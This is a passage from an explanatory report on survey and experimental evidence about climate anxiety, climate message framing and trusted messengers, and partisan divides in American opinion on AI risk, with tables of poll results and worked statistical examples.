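The participants were volunteers from commercial online panels, which miss people without internet access, a large group in some of these countries. The invitation did not mention the topic, so it should not have attracted worried people in particular. But more than a third of those who started the survey are missing from the results, and some may have left because the subject didn't interest them. Finland and India have equal weight in the overall averages. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the severity of anxiety or its effect on mental health. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey but had no role in the analysis.

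The survey is good evidence that worry is widespread among young people in very different countries, but it cannot show how many have a serious problem. *Hope and Fear* cites a 2023 American survey in which 38% of young adults reported effects on their daily lives, 12 points more than Hickman and colleagues had found in the United States.

### What random samples show

In the November 2025 Yale and George Mason survey, 48% of American adults felt moderately or very sad about global warming, 45% afraid and 40% hopeless. Hopelessness had risen from 29% in December 2022 and 34% in May 2025. The surveys use a panel that recruits people through randomly chosen addresses and phone numbers and lends computers to those who need them, which makes the samples more representative than those drawn from volunteers.

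Far fewer people have symptoms a doctor might ask about. In December 2022, 9% said they had been unable to stop or control their worrying about global warming on at least several of the previous 14 days. The same share had felt down, depressed or hopeless because of it. About 8% were discussing their feelings with a counsellor or would consider it.

These figures cover adults of all ages, but younger people report more distress. In YouGov's poll, which used a volunteer panel, 31% of adults under 45 said they felt distress about the climate, compared with 17% of those 45 and older. The gap between the parties was wider, with 36% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans reporting distress.

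### Whether anxious people do more or less

People who are more anxious about climate change do somewhat more about it on average. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 20 studies with 34,206 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between anxiety and environmental behaviour, so anxiety accounts for about 6% of the variation in that behaviour. The correlation was 0.36 for public action, such as activism and advocacy, and 0.22 for private behaviour, such as saving energy. This difference was smaller in studies that adjusted for other influences.

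Results vary widely around this average. According to the meta-analysis, the true correlation in a new setting could lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some groups anxious people may do less. Results for activism are especially mixed. Wolstenholme and colleagues cite a 32-country survey by Ogunbode and colleagues, in which anxiety was associated with environmental behaviour in 25 countries but with activism in only 12. They also cite an Australian study in which people who felt anxious or afraid took less collective action.

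Some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaires. One version of the anxiety scale includes questions about behaviour, so a study that uses the total score is partly comparing behaviour with itself. In *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students*, the behavioural part of the scale predicted American students' behaviour, while the parts about distress and disrupted life predicted little of it.

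People with more climate anxiety also tend to have poorer wellbeing. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (Gago, Sargisson and Milfont, 2024) found a correlation of −0.30 between wellbeing and scores on the Clayton and Karazsia scale. A larger analysis of 94 studies, led by Clara Kühner of Leipzig University, found that climate anxiety went with poorer wellbeing but also with more climate action, including activism and support for climate policies. Kühner called it a "double-edged sword" in an interview with Dunne (2025), in *What is 'climate anxiety'?*. She considers climate anxiety a normal reaction to a real threat, but says people need help if it disrupts their sleep or daily lives.

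### Why the correlation does not show what causes what

Anxiety may lead people to act, but acting may also make them anxious, since activists hear more bad news about the climate. Or a third factor, such as caring deeply about nature, may cause both.

Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are committed environmentalists. Of these, 60% are anxious about the climate and 50% go to a protest, but the anxious ones are no more likely to go than the others. Among the remaining 800 people, 10% are anxious and 5% protest, again with no link between the two. The town then has these totals:

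| | Environmentalists | Others | Whole town | Protesters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 120 | 80 | 200 | 60 + 4 = 64 (32%) |
| Not anxious | 80 | 720 | 800 | 40 + 36 = 76 (9.5%) |

In this hypothetical case, a third factor makes anxious people more than three times as likely to protest, although anxiety itself has no effect. The correlation is 0.26, slightly higher than the average in the meta-analysis. Real studies that adjusted for other factors, such as environmental attitudes, found a link just as strong. This is evidence against the third-factor explanation, but researchers can adjust only for what they have measured.

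Studies that follow the same people over time help establish whether anxiety or behaviour came first, but only 7 of the 60 results in the meta-analysis came from such studies. In one, by Pavani and colleagues, anxiety weakly predicted later behaviour (a coefficient of 0.15).

In *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) examined how taking action might affect climate distress. They surveyed 241 people in Britain aged 16 to 35, some of them environmental activists or volunteers, three times over a year. Activists and volunteers began with more climate distress than the others, but their wellbeing was higher throughout. Their distress rose further relative to the others' over the first six months, then fell below its starting level by twelve months. If action caused these changes, it first increased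 distress and later reduced it. But people chose their own groups, and many were already active when the study began, so the study cannot show what happens to someone who takes up activism.

*Experimental Tests of an Affective Pathway to Pro-Environmental Intentions* (2026) reports eight experiments, mostly with Austrian students, in which reading about the effects of climate change made people feel worse but no more willing to change their habits. In a further study of 135 people, those who deliberately intensified their feelings as they read also felt worse, but their intentions did not rise significantly. A few minutes of bad feeling is a poor test of what months of anxiety might do, and the questions were mainly about everyday habits rather than protest. Still, these experiments don't support the idea that making people feel bad is enough to make them act.

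### Who thinks it is too late

Fatalism is much less common than worry. In the May 2025 Yale and George Mason survey, 16% of Americans agreed that it is "already too late to do anything about global warming", including only 3% who agreed strongly, while 60% disagreed. About a third (34%) felt hopeless, so at least half of them did not say it was too late.

YouGov found that only 9% of Americans thought it was too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change. That is fewer than the 16% who agreed in another survey that it was too late to do anything, even though anyone who holds that view should also hold the milder one. The figures probably differ because YouGov asked people to choose among several views, whereas the other survey asked whether they agreed with a single statement.

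Pessimism about governments is far more widespread. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about six in ten Americans expect countries to do too little to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Among Democrats, the share rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026. People who expect this may still think the problem can be solved.

Fatalism seems to be more common in some other countries. Across 31 countries, about half of people reject the idea that it is too late, according to Ipsos' *People and Climate Change 2026* (2026). Ipsos iSay's *Earth Day 2026* (2026) found that 25% think climate change is already beyond control. In India, 62% say it may be too late to act, according to Ipsos' *Two in Three Indians Feel Climate Change May Be Beyond Control* (2026). India's high figure may partly reflect a habit of agreeing with survey statements. In the ten-country survey, 74% of young Indians said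 climate change made them think humanity was doomed, but 46% said it made them feel optimistic, more than in most of the other countries.

Fatalists are not always distressed. Swissinfo reports that 29% of Swiss people think it is too late, a higher share than in neighbouring countries, although the Swiss seem less concerned about climate change and more confident in their government's strategy. The evidence on age is old and comes from a 2017 international survey described in HuffPost's *Climate optimism versus fatalism*. In that survey, 22% of people aged 16 to 34 thought it was too late to stop climate change, and the share among under-35s in the United States was 29%.

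Mann's claim that fatalists stop acting is therefore still largely untested. The meta-analyses measured anxiety rather than fatalism, and an anxious person may believe that much can still be saved.

### Whether messages or conditions cause the distress

There is evidence that climate messages contribute to anxiety and fatalism. Kühner's analysis found more anxiety among people who regularly encounter information about climate change, and the Austrian experiments show that such information can lower people's mood at least briefly. Some of Thompson's participants said that media coverage made them feel hopeless, but that hopeful stories encouraged them to act. According to the HuffPost article, young people are fatalistic because they hear much more about problems than solutions. But anxious people may seek out climate news, and climate scientists and journalists may have chosen their work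 because they were already worried.

Climate anxiety also reflects real conditions. Hickman and colleagues found more worry and disruption to daily life in poorer countries that climate change affects more directly. Portugal, which had suffered severe wildfires since 2017, was the most worried of the richer countries. In an American survey of young people, distress rose with the number of kinds of severe weather they said their area had experienced. The rise was equally steep whatever their party, Eric Lewandowski told Inside Climate News (*The Depths of Their Discontent*). People who worry about the climate may notice or remember more severe weather, but party loyalty alone would not produce this pattern.

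Governments' behaviour may be another cause. In the ten-country survey, young people who felt betrayed by governments had more negative thoughts about climate change, even compared with others who were equally worried. Feeling betrayed could cause such thoughts or result from them.

American trends suggest that the amount of climate news is not the main influence on worry or hopelessness. The share of adults who hear about global warming in the media at least once a month fell from a peak of 57% in 2021–22 to 39% in April 2026, but worry hardly changed and hopelessness rose. One possible reason is that coverage may have become gloomier as it became less frequent. Political events may also have contributed, since hopelessness rose six points between May and November 2025, during the first year of Trump's second term.

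## Whether tailored frames and trusted messengers narrow the divide

In YouGov's poll, Democrats were four times as likely as Republicans to report distress about the climate, so a message written for one party may not suit the other. Communicators have tried to solve this by giving different reasons to act, writing separate messages for different groups, and using speakers the audience already trusts. To narrow the partisan divide, a message has to change Republicans' views more than Democrats'.

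### Reasons other than the climate

A campaigner who wants a city to replace its diesel buses can argue that cleaner air prevents asthma (a health frame), that building electric buses creates jobs (an economic frame), that the country will import less oil from hostile governments (a security frame), or that people have a duty to keep the natural world clean (a moral frame). The campaigner hopes that someone with no interest in the climate will care about one of these other reasons.

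Matthew Nisbet, a communication researcher, promoted this approach in a 2007 commentary in *Science*, before anyone had tested it on climate change. He and his colleagues began testing it in 2010. He recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics* that the first results were encouraging. Describing climate change as a health problem made people more hopeful than describing it as an environmental or security threat, and reduced anger among people who doubted the problem. Researchers from Cornell University then questioned passengers on a Seattle ferry about damage to the ocean. Right-leaning passengers were more willing to regulate the fossil fuel industry when the information they received stressed human health instead of ecosystems.

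Economic and security frames had mixed results. *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (McCright, Charters and colleagues, 2016) describes a British experiment by Lockwood in which an argument about energy security raised support for renewable energy. An argument about economic opportunity lowered it, probably because people expected the new jobs to go abroad. Neither argument changed support for energy efficiency rules or for aid to developing countries.

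Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, report two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total. Participants read either a text that justified climate policy by the dangers it would reduce, or an alternative text that said it would benefit the economy, strengthen communities or prevent illness. Support for climate policies and willingness to act hardly differed between the texts. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the alternative texts appeared to lower support, though chance could explain this.

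The experiments compared the other reasons with the usual argument from climate danger, so they suggest that the alternatives work no better than that argument, not that arguments have no effect. Bernauer and McGrath think most participants had already heard the competing claims and settled their views. They advise policymakers to keep stressing the danger, because changing the argument would use up money and public attention for an uncertain gain.

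A health frame did little better in the 2026 comparison of 17 messages by Goldwert and colleagues. The message called climate change the biggest global health threat of the century. It seemed to increase financial advocacy, which meant donating to climate groups and promising to leave banks that fund fossil fuels, but the effect was no longer significant after the team corrected for making 68 comparisons with the control group. With that many comparisons, three or four would look significant by chance even if no message worked.

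### Moral reframing

In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) trace part of the divide to moral language. Psychologists who study moral values distinguish concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals give more weight to harm and fairness, and conservatives to the other three. Feinberg and Willer had readers score 232 newspaper opinion articles about the environment for each concern, from 0 to 6. Harm had the highest average score, 2.47, and purity had the lowest, 1.24.

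In another of their studies, 187 people read about a man's day and rated how moral he was. Liberals rated him 3.59 out of 6 when he threw a plastic bottle in the rubbish and 4.31 when the story did not mention the bottle. Conservatives' ratings did not clearly differ between the two versions.

The main experiment tested whether different moral language could persuade conservatives. Its 308 participants were each assigned one of three texts. The harm text described the destruction of nature, with pictures of tree stumps and a barren reef. The purity text described contamination, with pictures of a smog-covered city, a forest full of garbage and a person drinking dirty water. The third text was a history of neckties.

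More conservative participants favoured environmental protection more after reading the purity text than after reading either of the other texts, while liberals answered much the same after all three. After the purity text, liberals and conservatives did not clearly differ in their environmental attitudes or their support for environmental laws. They still differed over whether global warming was real and caused by humans, but the gap was about half as large as after the history of neckties.

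The sample leaned left, so this result may not hold for American conservatives in general. On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), participants averaged 3.06, with a standard deviation of 1.32. When Feinberg and Willer report results for "more conservative" participants, they mean people one standard deviation above that average, at 4.38, which is barely to the right of the midpoint of 4. The purity text was also about pollution, which many people who doubt global warming already dislike.

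The megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues is stronger evidence because it was a hundred times larger and measured real donations. Its purity message did mention carbon emissions. Among Republicans, the message raised financial advocacy by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2 to 11. But it also appealed to national pride, with phrases such as "our sacred natural monuments and symbols", so the purity framing may not explain the whole effect.

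### When an opponent answers

Most framing experiments show people one side of an argument. Matthew Nisbet now calls himself a sceptic, partly because the political scientist James Druckman pointed out that such experiments leave out the competing arguments people hear in daily life.

Political scientists often treat an opinion as a weighted average. A person rates a policy on each thing she cares about and gives some of those things more weight. A frame can change her opinion by changing the weights, even if she learns nothing new. In an invented example, a woman rates a climate bill +6 for national security and −4 for cost.

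| What she has seen | Weight on security / cost | Rating for security / cost | Overall opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% / 50% | +6 / −4 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| An advertisement about security | 75% / 25% | +6 / −4 | 4.5 − 1 = +3.5 |
| Advertisements about security and cost | 50% / 50% | +6 / −4 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| An advertisement about security and an article denying that warming is real | 50% / 50% | +2 / −4 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

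The advertisement about cost cancels the effect of the first advertisement by drawing her attention back to cost. The denial article does more damage because it makes her think the bill would do less for security.

In *Attitude Change in Competitive Framing Environments?* (2013), a team led by Erik Nisbet directly observed the change in how much weight people give a consideration. They showed Americans a 45-second video that presented climate change as either an environmental disaster or a threat to national security. People who saw only the security video gave security more importance when they judged climate policy. Those who also saw a video about the cost of regulation did not, although they found the two videos about equally credible.

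More surprisingly, the videos changed support for climate policy only when people saw both sides, and the change depended on how open-minded they were. Hearing an objection may have prompted some people to think the issue through. But the experiment had only about 200 people in each condition and measured open-mindedness with three questions, so this finding needs to be replicated.

McCright and colleagues tested frames against outright denial by assigning each of 1,591 Americans one of ten versions of a news article. Each version argued for climate action on grounds of economic opportunity, national security, Christian stewardship or public health, or used no special frame. Half of the versions also included claims that human-caused warming is not real. The four frames had little or no effect on beliefs about climate change. The denial claims reduced belief in warming, trust in climate science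 and support for cutting emissions, with the largest effects among conservatives.

The participants were paid online workers who were more liberal and less religious than the country as a whole, which may have weakened the effect of the stewardship frame. Still, the experiment suggests that one article containing denial can widen the divide more easily than a well-chosen reason for action can narrow it.

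### How researchers find the Six Americas

Audience segmentation starts by studying people rather than messages. In 2008, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities asked Americans 36 questions about their beliefs, behaviour and policy preferences on global warming. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to look for groups of people who tended to give similar answers.

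The method begins with a guess about how large each group is and how its members answer each question. It calculates the probability that each person belongs to each group, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Researchers run it with different numbers of groups and choose the number whose groups fit the answers well and make sense.

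Suppose two groups are the same size. In the first, 90% are worried about warming and 80% expect it to harm them. In the second, the figures are 10% and 20%. For a man who is worried and expects harm, the first group scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so he has a 97% chance of belonging to the first. For a man who is worried but expects no harm, the scores are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. His chance of belonging to the first group is only 69%, so a researcher who puts him there has a 31% chance of being wrong.

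The Yale team later reduced the 36 questions to four. These cover how important global warming is to a person, how worried she is about it, and how much she thinks it will harm her and future generations. A formula based on earlier respondents assigns her to the group that best fits her answers. A charity can use the short version to segment its own mailing list cheaply, but it will misclassify more people than with the full set.

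The table shows the change over ten years, based on Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal, in *Global Warming’s Six Americas, Fall 2024*.

| Group | Typical view of global warming | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | It is real, caused by humans and urgent | 15% | 26% |
| Concerned | It is real and serious, but less urgent | 32% | 28% |
| Cautious | Undecided about whether it is real or serious | 23% | 18% |
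| Disengaged, Doubtful and Dismissive | Little knowledge of it, doubt about it, or firm rejection | 30% | 28% |

*Global Warming's Six Americas, December 2022*, by Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, gives a separate breakdown of the last row. The Doubtful and the Dismissive then each made up 11% of the public, so most people who are not alarmed are not firm deniers.

The groups look more distinct than they are. Apart from the Disengaged, they are ordered from most to least concerned, and latent class analysis can divide a continuous range of opinion into groups. Many people are close to a boundary between groups. The Alarmed fell from 33% to 26% of Americans between September 2021 and December 2022, which could mean that some people changed their minds or that many became slightly less worried.

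### Whether tailoring beats one good message

Leiserowitz and colleagues suggest different messages for different groups. The Alarmed and Concerned mostly want to hear about solutions, so they may respond best to requests to get involved. The Cautious and Doubtful want to know about causes and evidence, so a message about scientific agreement may suit them better. This advice is based on what people say they want to know. Testing it would require giving some people the message meant for their group and everyone else one common message.

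The megastudy by Goldwert and colleagues allows a rough version of that test, with parties in place of segments. Across the whole sample, the message about purity raised financial advocacy the most, by 6 points. It was also the best message for Republicans, with a gain of 7 points, while the letter to a future generation was best for Democrats, also with 7 points. Sending each party its own best message would therefore gain about one point at most over sending everyone the purity message. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the lead of the best of 17 messages is usually due partly to luck. For public advocacy, the message about successful campaigns was best both overall and for Democrats, so Democrats would gain nothing from a special version.

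A second large comparison favours shared messages. Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer and their colleagues tested the ten climate messages that researchers cite most often. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that several shifted attitudes among both Democrats and Republicans. Messages about scientific agreement did most to raise belief that the world has warmed, but only by a few percentage points. None of the ten made people more likely to say they would donate.

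Tailoring may be more useful for avoiding messages that backfire. McCright and colleagues describe an experiment by Hart and Nisbet in which people read about victims of climate change who were either local and similar to them or distant and different. Democrats became more supportive of climate policy either way. Reading about local victims didn't change Republicans' support, but reading about distant ones reduced it. A campaign that sent everyone the story about distant victims would have widened the partisan gap.

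AI models can now tailor a message to one person. For *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) asked American parents for their child's name, age, gender and location. GPT-4 then wrote two letters as if from that child in 2050, one describing life after the country had acted on climate change and the other after it had not. Other parents received AI-written letters from a stranger in 2050 or a plain report on the same two futures.

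Both kinds of letter increased the 1,654 parents' empathy for people living in 2050 by more than half a point on the scale, but neither clearly changed support for climate policies or donations. Support for a package of climate policies, rated from 1 to 7, was 0.05 points lower after the child's letter than after the report (margin of error −0.25 to 0.14). Donations of a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity were 4 percentage points more common (margin of error −2 to 10). A letter from the parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger.

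One possible reason is that parents who read the letters thought the good future was less likely than parents who read the report did. Powdthavee and colleagues found this difference in an unplanned analysis, though it fits the evidence that people act when they expect success.

The researchers had planned in advance to analyse only parents who opened both scenarios, which left out almost a third. If the three groups began at equal size, about 82% of parents assigned the report stayed in, but only about 60% of those assigned their child's letter, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike. If the keenest parents persisted with the letters, this should have made the letters look more effective than they were. However, the control group had read a full account of both futures, which made it harder for the letters to show an added effect.

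### Speakers from the audience's own side

Researchers measure a messenger effect by keeping the words the same and changing the speaker. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, attributed the same corrections of false claims about climate science to Republicans, Democrats or scientists. Corrections attributed to Republicans worked best, including among Republican participants.

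One explanation is that people learn more from a speaker who seems to be speaking against his own interest. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that warming is dangerous. She expects 90% of Democratic politicians to call it dangerous if it is, and 80% to do so even if it isn't. Her figures for Republican politicians are 20% and 5%. A warning from a Democrat raises her estimate only to (0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 43%. The same warning from a Republican raises it to (0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 73%.

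A Republican messenger can persuade other Republicans about climate risk only while they still see him as one of them. Voters may decide that a dissenter has left their side, as Bob Inglis found when he lost his seat in Congress in 2010 after proposing a carbon tax. A messenger who has to keep giving unwelcome warnings may lose the trust that made him effective.

Television weather presenters have viewers in both parties and no obvious political stake. In *Localized Climate Reporting by TV Weathercasters*, Feygina, Myers and colleagues (2020) had local news viewers in Chicago and Miami watch either three short reports on climate change in their city or three ordinary weather reports. Those who saw the climate reports were more likely to say that climate change is happening, is caused by humans and is harming their community. Because both groups watched a familiar presenter, the experiment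 shows that presenters can teach viewers about climate change, but it does not show whether they do so better than other people would.

Raising conservatives' trust in scientists has proved difficult. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2025 experiment by Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens, in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change how much they trusted scientists. It may be easier to use messengers conservatives already trust.

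The megastudy also tested a bipartisan endorsement, in a message that described Joe Biden and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell celebrating the same infrastructure law. The message did not rank first on any of the main outcomes.

### A month of advertising in two districts

The best test outside a survey is *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021), by Matthew Goldberg and his colleagues at Yale. In 2019 they ran online video advertisements for a month in two congressional districts. The speakers included evangelical Christians and retired military officers (The Journalist's Resource's *After an experimental online advertising campaign, Republicans shifted their views*). In one advertisement, a retired Air Force general, Ron Keys, described the military bases at risk from rising seas. In another, Inglis said that climate solutions need not mean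 bigger government (BusinessLIVE's *Republicans fighting climate change shape into a faction* (2021)).

The team targeted conservatives in the middle of the range of climate beliefs, whom Goldberg expected to be easier to persuade. An advertising company used models to find them, then showed them the videos as often as possible in selected ZIP codes, Grist reported.

*Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021) used surveys of 1,600 residents before and after the campaign and found that Republicans' understanding of climate change had risen by several percentage points. They became more likely to say that warming is real, harmful and caused by humans. This gain is more impressive than a similar one in a survey experiment, because people saw the videos among everything else on their screens and could ignore them.

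The exact size of the gain is uncertain. If a third of the 1,600 were Republicans and half of those lived in the selected ZIP codes, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Adjusting for other differences between people can narrow that margin but not remove it. The campaign also changed the speaker and the argument together, so we cannot tell whether Keys persuaded people because he was a general or because he talked about military bases.

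According to The Journalist's Resource, some Democrats who saw the videos also became more convinced, which reduces the effect on the gap. Goldberg and his colleagues caution that changing people's beliefs does not always change their behaviour or policy support.

### How the effects compare

The studies use different scales, so the table shows the best available figure for each and whether anyone checked if the effect lasted.

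| Method | Study | Effect | Later follow-up | Real setting or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, community and health frames | Bernauer and McGrath | None detected on policy support | None | No |
| Four frames, with and without denial | McCright and colleagues | Little or none on beliefs | None | No |
| Purity text | Feinberg and Willer | Up 0.39 points on environmental attitudes among more conservative participants, compared with neutral text | None | No |
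| Purity and national pride | Goldwert and colleagues | Up 7 points on financial advocacy among Republicans (0.23 standard deviations) | Two weeks, but too few replies to judge | Real donations, within a survey |
| AI-written letter from own child | Powdthavee and colleagues | Down 0.05 points out of 7 on policy support, which could be chance | None | Real donations, within a survey |
| Ten most-cited messages | Reinhart and Pobis, on Voelkel's study | Up a few percentage points on belief at most | Effects described as short-term | No |
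| Republican, military and evangelical speakers | Goldberg's field test | Up several percentage points on Republicans' beliefs | Surveyed after the month of advertising | Yes, for beliefs |

No frame or messenger in the table has a proven lasting effect. Voelkel compares a single message to a session of physical therapy, which has to be repeated to do lasting good. Participants in the eight-week smartphone experiment with moral arguments reported more activism during the study, which is some evidence that repetition helps, but the experiment was not designed to convert conservatives.

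Only the advertising campaign changed beliefs outside a survey, and only for the purity message is there good evidence of a change in what Republicans do with their money. Nobody has combined the two by running purity advertisements in a few districts and counting donations or letters to Congress. In The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), Vlasceanu and Goldwert said the main obstacle now is putting the findings of controlled experiments into practice. A campaign can mix approaches such as moral language and bipartisan support in one pitch, but the experiments tested most of these separately, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects.

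These gains are small compared with the partisan divide. Gallup finds a 62-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether human pollution is the main cause of warming. If a month of advertising raised the share who agree by 4 points among Republicans and 1 point among Democrats, the gap would fall to 59. Closing it would take about 20 more such campaigns, assuming that their effects added up and did not fade, and that opponents did not respond.

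## Whether opinion on AI risk is dividing by party

The partisan divide over AI risk is much smaller than the 62-point gap over the cause of global warming. In June 2025, Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about AI in daily life. By September 2026, some pollsters were finding gaps of more than 20 points while others still found the parties close together, depending largely on what they asked.

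### The polls in date order

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) has the longest record of opinion by party. Pew asked Americans whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited. Republicans were the more concerned party in 2021 and 2023, but their share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025. The Democratic share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Most of the Democratic rise came while Joe Biden was president, so Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 cannot explain that part. His return may have reassured Republicans and worried Democrats.

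Pollsters asked about AI much more often in 2026. In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov found that majorities of both parties thought AI was advancing too quickly. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that nearly equal shares of the two parties saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Three more polls followed in the second half of September, after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had dismissed the idea. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked whether safety or innovation mattered more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports how many people call the risks very serious. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives the results of the third poll, which AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research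 centre at the University of Chicago, conducted on the speed of development.

| Date | Poll | Share who say that | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Pew Research Center | AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| May–June 2026 | YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| July 2026 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 |
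| September 15–16, 2026 | *Trump and AI* | safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| September 18–21, 2026 | YouGov | the risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| September 24–28, 2026 | Labow, for AP-NORC | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The last column may not show a trend, because the polls differ in method and wording. Two of them asked about speed, and the gap grew from 5 points to 22 between them. But YouGov draws its samples from volunteers, and AP-NORC from a panel it recruits at random. About 12% of people in the YouGov poll chose none of the three speeds on offer, compared with about 1% in the AP-NORC poll. AP-NORC also asked about AI "in the U.S.", which may have reminded some Republicans of the race with China. Changes in wording can shift results even when the pollster is the same. In early May, YouGov asked a similar question and found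 that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, six points higher than in its poll three weeks later.

The other large gap was on whether the risks are very serious, which is a stricter question than the Wisconsin one. Nearly everyone in both parties may have seen some risk while more Democrats thought it was very serious, so a 1-point gap and a 24-point gap could both have been accurate in the same month.

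Still, the gap that AP-NORC found is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the gap is new, it looks more like partisan sorting than a general rise in alarm, because almost the same share of Americans said in both polls that AI was moving too fast (65% and 64%).

### The same people, four months apart

Asking the same people the same questions twice is a better way to look for a trend. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this with surveys in February–March and June–July. Of the 1,320 people in the second survey, 1,241 had also answered the first.

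| Share who say that | February–March: Democrats / Republicans | Gap (points) | June–July: Democrats / Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% / 53% | 24 | 80% / 58% | 22 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45% / 38% | 7 | 41% / 36% | 5 |
| they oppose new data centres in their area | 57% / 39% | 18 | 69% / 54% | 15 |

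None of the gaps grew. Each has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the small declines may be due to chance, but the parties clearly did not move far apart in those months. The gap over regulation (first row) was already wide in February, long before Trump's remarks in September, though more than half of Republicans still thought government had done too little.

The second survey ended on July 19, so it cannot show what happened in September. Krosnick and colleagues could link the climate divide to the Kyoto campaign of 1997 because they had asked identical questions just before and after it. A third Annenberg survey would allow nearly the same comparison for AI.

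### Where the parties agree and where they do not

AP-NORC found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. About eight in ten adults rate the first two as extremely or very important, and about half say the same of innovation, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Republicans give more weight to economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats give more to limiting environmental harm. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, compared AI with other energy-intensive industries and found that Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about all of them, but that the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

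National figures can also put an upper limit on how divided the parties are. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. If Republicans are 30% of adults and every opponent is a Republican, then 30% of Republicans (9 ÷ 30) would oppose the requirement and most of the rest would support it. This reasoning works less well for the 73% who were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, because the 25% who were not concerned could include most Republicans.

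Competition with China divides people who agree that AI is dangerous. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but are split on whether to slow down if that means falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A Republican can therefore think AI might destroy humanity and still oppose a pause if he expects China to keep developing AI.

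The parties also trust different regulators. In March 2025, Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were about 33% and 54%. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China. Trump had been in office for two months, and some of this gap probably reflects opinions of him more than opinions of AI. In the September poll of likely voters, 40% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats approved of his AI policy.

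Republicans are more hopeful than Democrats about how AI will affect them. In the May–June YouGov poll, 46% of Republicans expected AI to make their own lives better and 28% expected it to make them worse, while more Democrats expected harm than benefit. In the first of its two surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

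Opinion of some AI companies has also become more divided by party. Axios reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with 1 point in 2024. The gaps for Nvidia and Meta also widened. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, although it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let the government use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their view of AI had become more positive over the past year.

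Neither party has made AI its own issue. In an NBC News survey from March 2026, a plurality of voters thought neither party was handling AI policy well, according to Smith (2026), in *Poll*. Since then pollsters have disagreed about which party voters prefer on AI:

- Fox News (2026) found in April that 51% of voters preferred the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.
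- A New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge, as Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.
- Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from the same month, gave Democrats a significant advantage.
- AP-NORC allowed people to reject both parties, and 39% did, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

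Voters seem to have no firm view, and when a pollster makes them pick a party, small differences in method can change which party comes out ahead.

### What sets off partisan conflict among legislators

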